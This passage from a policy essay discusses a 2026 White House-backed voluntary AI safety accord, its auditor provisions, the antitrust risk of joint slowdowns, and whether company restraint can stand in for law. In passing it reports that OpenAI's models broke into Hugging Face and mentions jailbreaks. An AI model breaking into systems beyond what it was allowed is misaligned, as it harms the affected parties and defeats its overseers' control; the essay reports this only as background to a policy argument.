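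Some signatories were already taking some of these steps, but the accord calls for something new from others. In July the Future of Life Institute had urged Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits of their safety policies. Giving safety staff real authority could also matter. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

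The accord does much less about misuse. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A model that follows a criminal's instructions might pass that test. No step specifies when a company should withhold or delay a model, which is what Amodei had been asking for. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but the six signatories include neither company and no foreign developer.

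The December dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges. Outsiders can compare the White House's statement, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, with what companies announce in January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't require a company to reveal what its auditor finds. If every company hires an auditor on time but keeps the report private, the public may know no more than it did about the 2023 pledges.

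The choice of auditor is another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of companies' security and AI systems and would gain from strict rules about who may carry them out. The question is still a good one, because an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep that company happy.

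### The antitrust problem

If the companies had agreed to a real slowdown, they might have broken the law. American antitrust law lets a company hold back a product for its own reasons, but it restricts agreements between competitors to do so. Customers usually lose from such agreements, because they wait longer for a better product and no rival has a reason to offer it sooner.

On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Musk's Grok. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will probably struggle if public statements are their main evidence. Executives can favor a slowdown for similar reasons without having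 made an agreement, and the law generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules, even when they ask together.

The companies can't rely on good intentions as a defense, though. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defense and told the engineers to take the argument to Congress. An AI company that defended a joint delay by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous would face the same difficulty.

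The damages could also be large. If, to use invented figures, a court found that an illegal delay had cost 10 million subscribers $5 each, the loss would be $50 million. Antitrust law triples damages in private lawsuits, so the companies would owe $150 million. A company could therefore risk far more by agreeing with its rivals to wait than by breaking its own safety policy in California.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for different activities. Companies can probably share ways of testing models, or warn each other about jailbreaks, without much legal risk. Anthropic was already drafting its scale for jailbreaks with three competitors. A promise to delay a launch if a rival does the same is much riskier legally, but it is the kind that could produce the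 better outcome in the two-developer game. A waiver limited to safety talks might not cover such a promise.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That caution is reasonable because companies could use an exemption to keep prices high or shut out newcomers while claiming to act for safety. Guidance would be enough to reassure companies that want to share test results. But it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so companies would probably still see a joint delay as legally risky.

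A law that set the same release conditions for every company would mostly avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law and none would need a promise from its rivals.

### Does restraint replace law or need it?

People who think company restraint makes law unnecessary point out that companies know their own models best. Trump said outsiders would find the models hard to inspect because "they're very complex." A company can also act on a worrying test result within days, while Congress may take years. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the ideas in an earlier House report on AI had already been "rendered obsolete". Events in 2026 give this view some support. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to, whereas the government issued its order against Fable 5 in response to a jailbreak that added very little danger.

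Trump also argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, and companies face lawsuits when things go wrong. OpenAI, for instance, faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. If courts made developers pay for the harm their models cause, restraint might make financial sense even without a regulator.

Those arguments work best for harms that are small enough to repair and easy to trace. Prosecuting someone after a biological attack can't undo the harm, and Anthropic told investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. One company's self-restraint also doesn't stop other companies from releasing what it withholds. While OpenAI held back voice cloning, most of the sellers Consumer Reports tested had no real check that the speaker had consented.

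A more modest view is that voluntary restraint supplies the law with tested standards. Legislators rarely know which safeguards are practical, and a company that has used one for a year can show them that it is. SB 53 takes this approach. Its findings describe published safety policies as an industry practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, and the law makes that practice compulsory. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends this method, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Stelling and colleagues add that one company's commitment is evidence against others who call the same commitment impractical.

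This account of how the state laws came about seems accurate, but a law that copies company policies also copies their weaknesses. If the policies have vague thresholds, the law enforces vague thresholds, and if companies drop the promise to pause, the law can no longer enforce it. The standards that survive also tend to be the ones that burden companies least. CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals had failed and that the bills that became law were close to industry practice. Nobody has shown that those practices are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

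The best-supported argument is that restraint will not survive competition without law. All four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause within about two years of Seoul, and Anthropic gave competition and the lack of effective regulation as reasons. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the accord that only liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. The antitrust suit strengthens this argument because it makes an agreement among the companies, the obvious private solution, legally dangerous.

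Even so, a law helps only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what a company would gain. California's maximum fine is too small for that, and an American law can't stop a developer in China from publishing a model's weights. Law may also matter less when a company has a clear lead, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview.

Other critics suspect that companies warn about their products to shape the law in their favor. They can point to how close the companies are to the people who write the rules. Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had themselves drafted the principles behind the September accord. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Anthropic published a model for transparency laws while states were debating their bills, and CSIS was surprised that it was the only framework in its comparison with no measures to protect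 model weights. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that it was also a risk to let "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else.

SB 53 is a poor example of a law that large companies use against small ones, because most of its duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter and several industry groups as opposing the bill or demanding changes, which suggests that much of the industry did not see the bill as a benefit. A warning can also be true even if the company that issues it benefits. Tests by AISI, the British testing body, confirmed much of what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview.

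The suspicion is more convincing as a doubt about what companies ask for than as a doubt about whether the danger is real. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, would not have required the company to withhold Mythos Preview or to keep its promise to pause. In June, Amodei asked the government to take the power to block dangerous models, which could have prevented Anthropic from launching a model. No American law had created that power by December.
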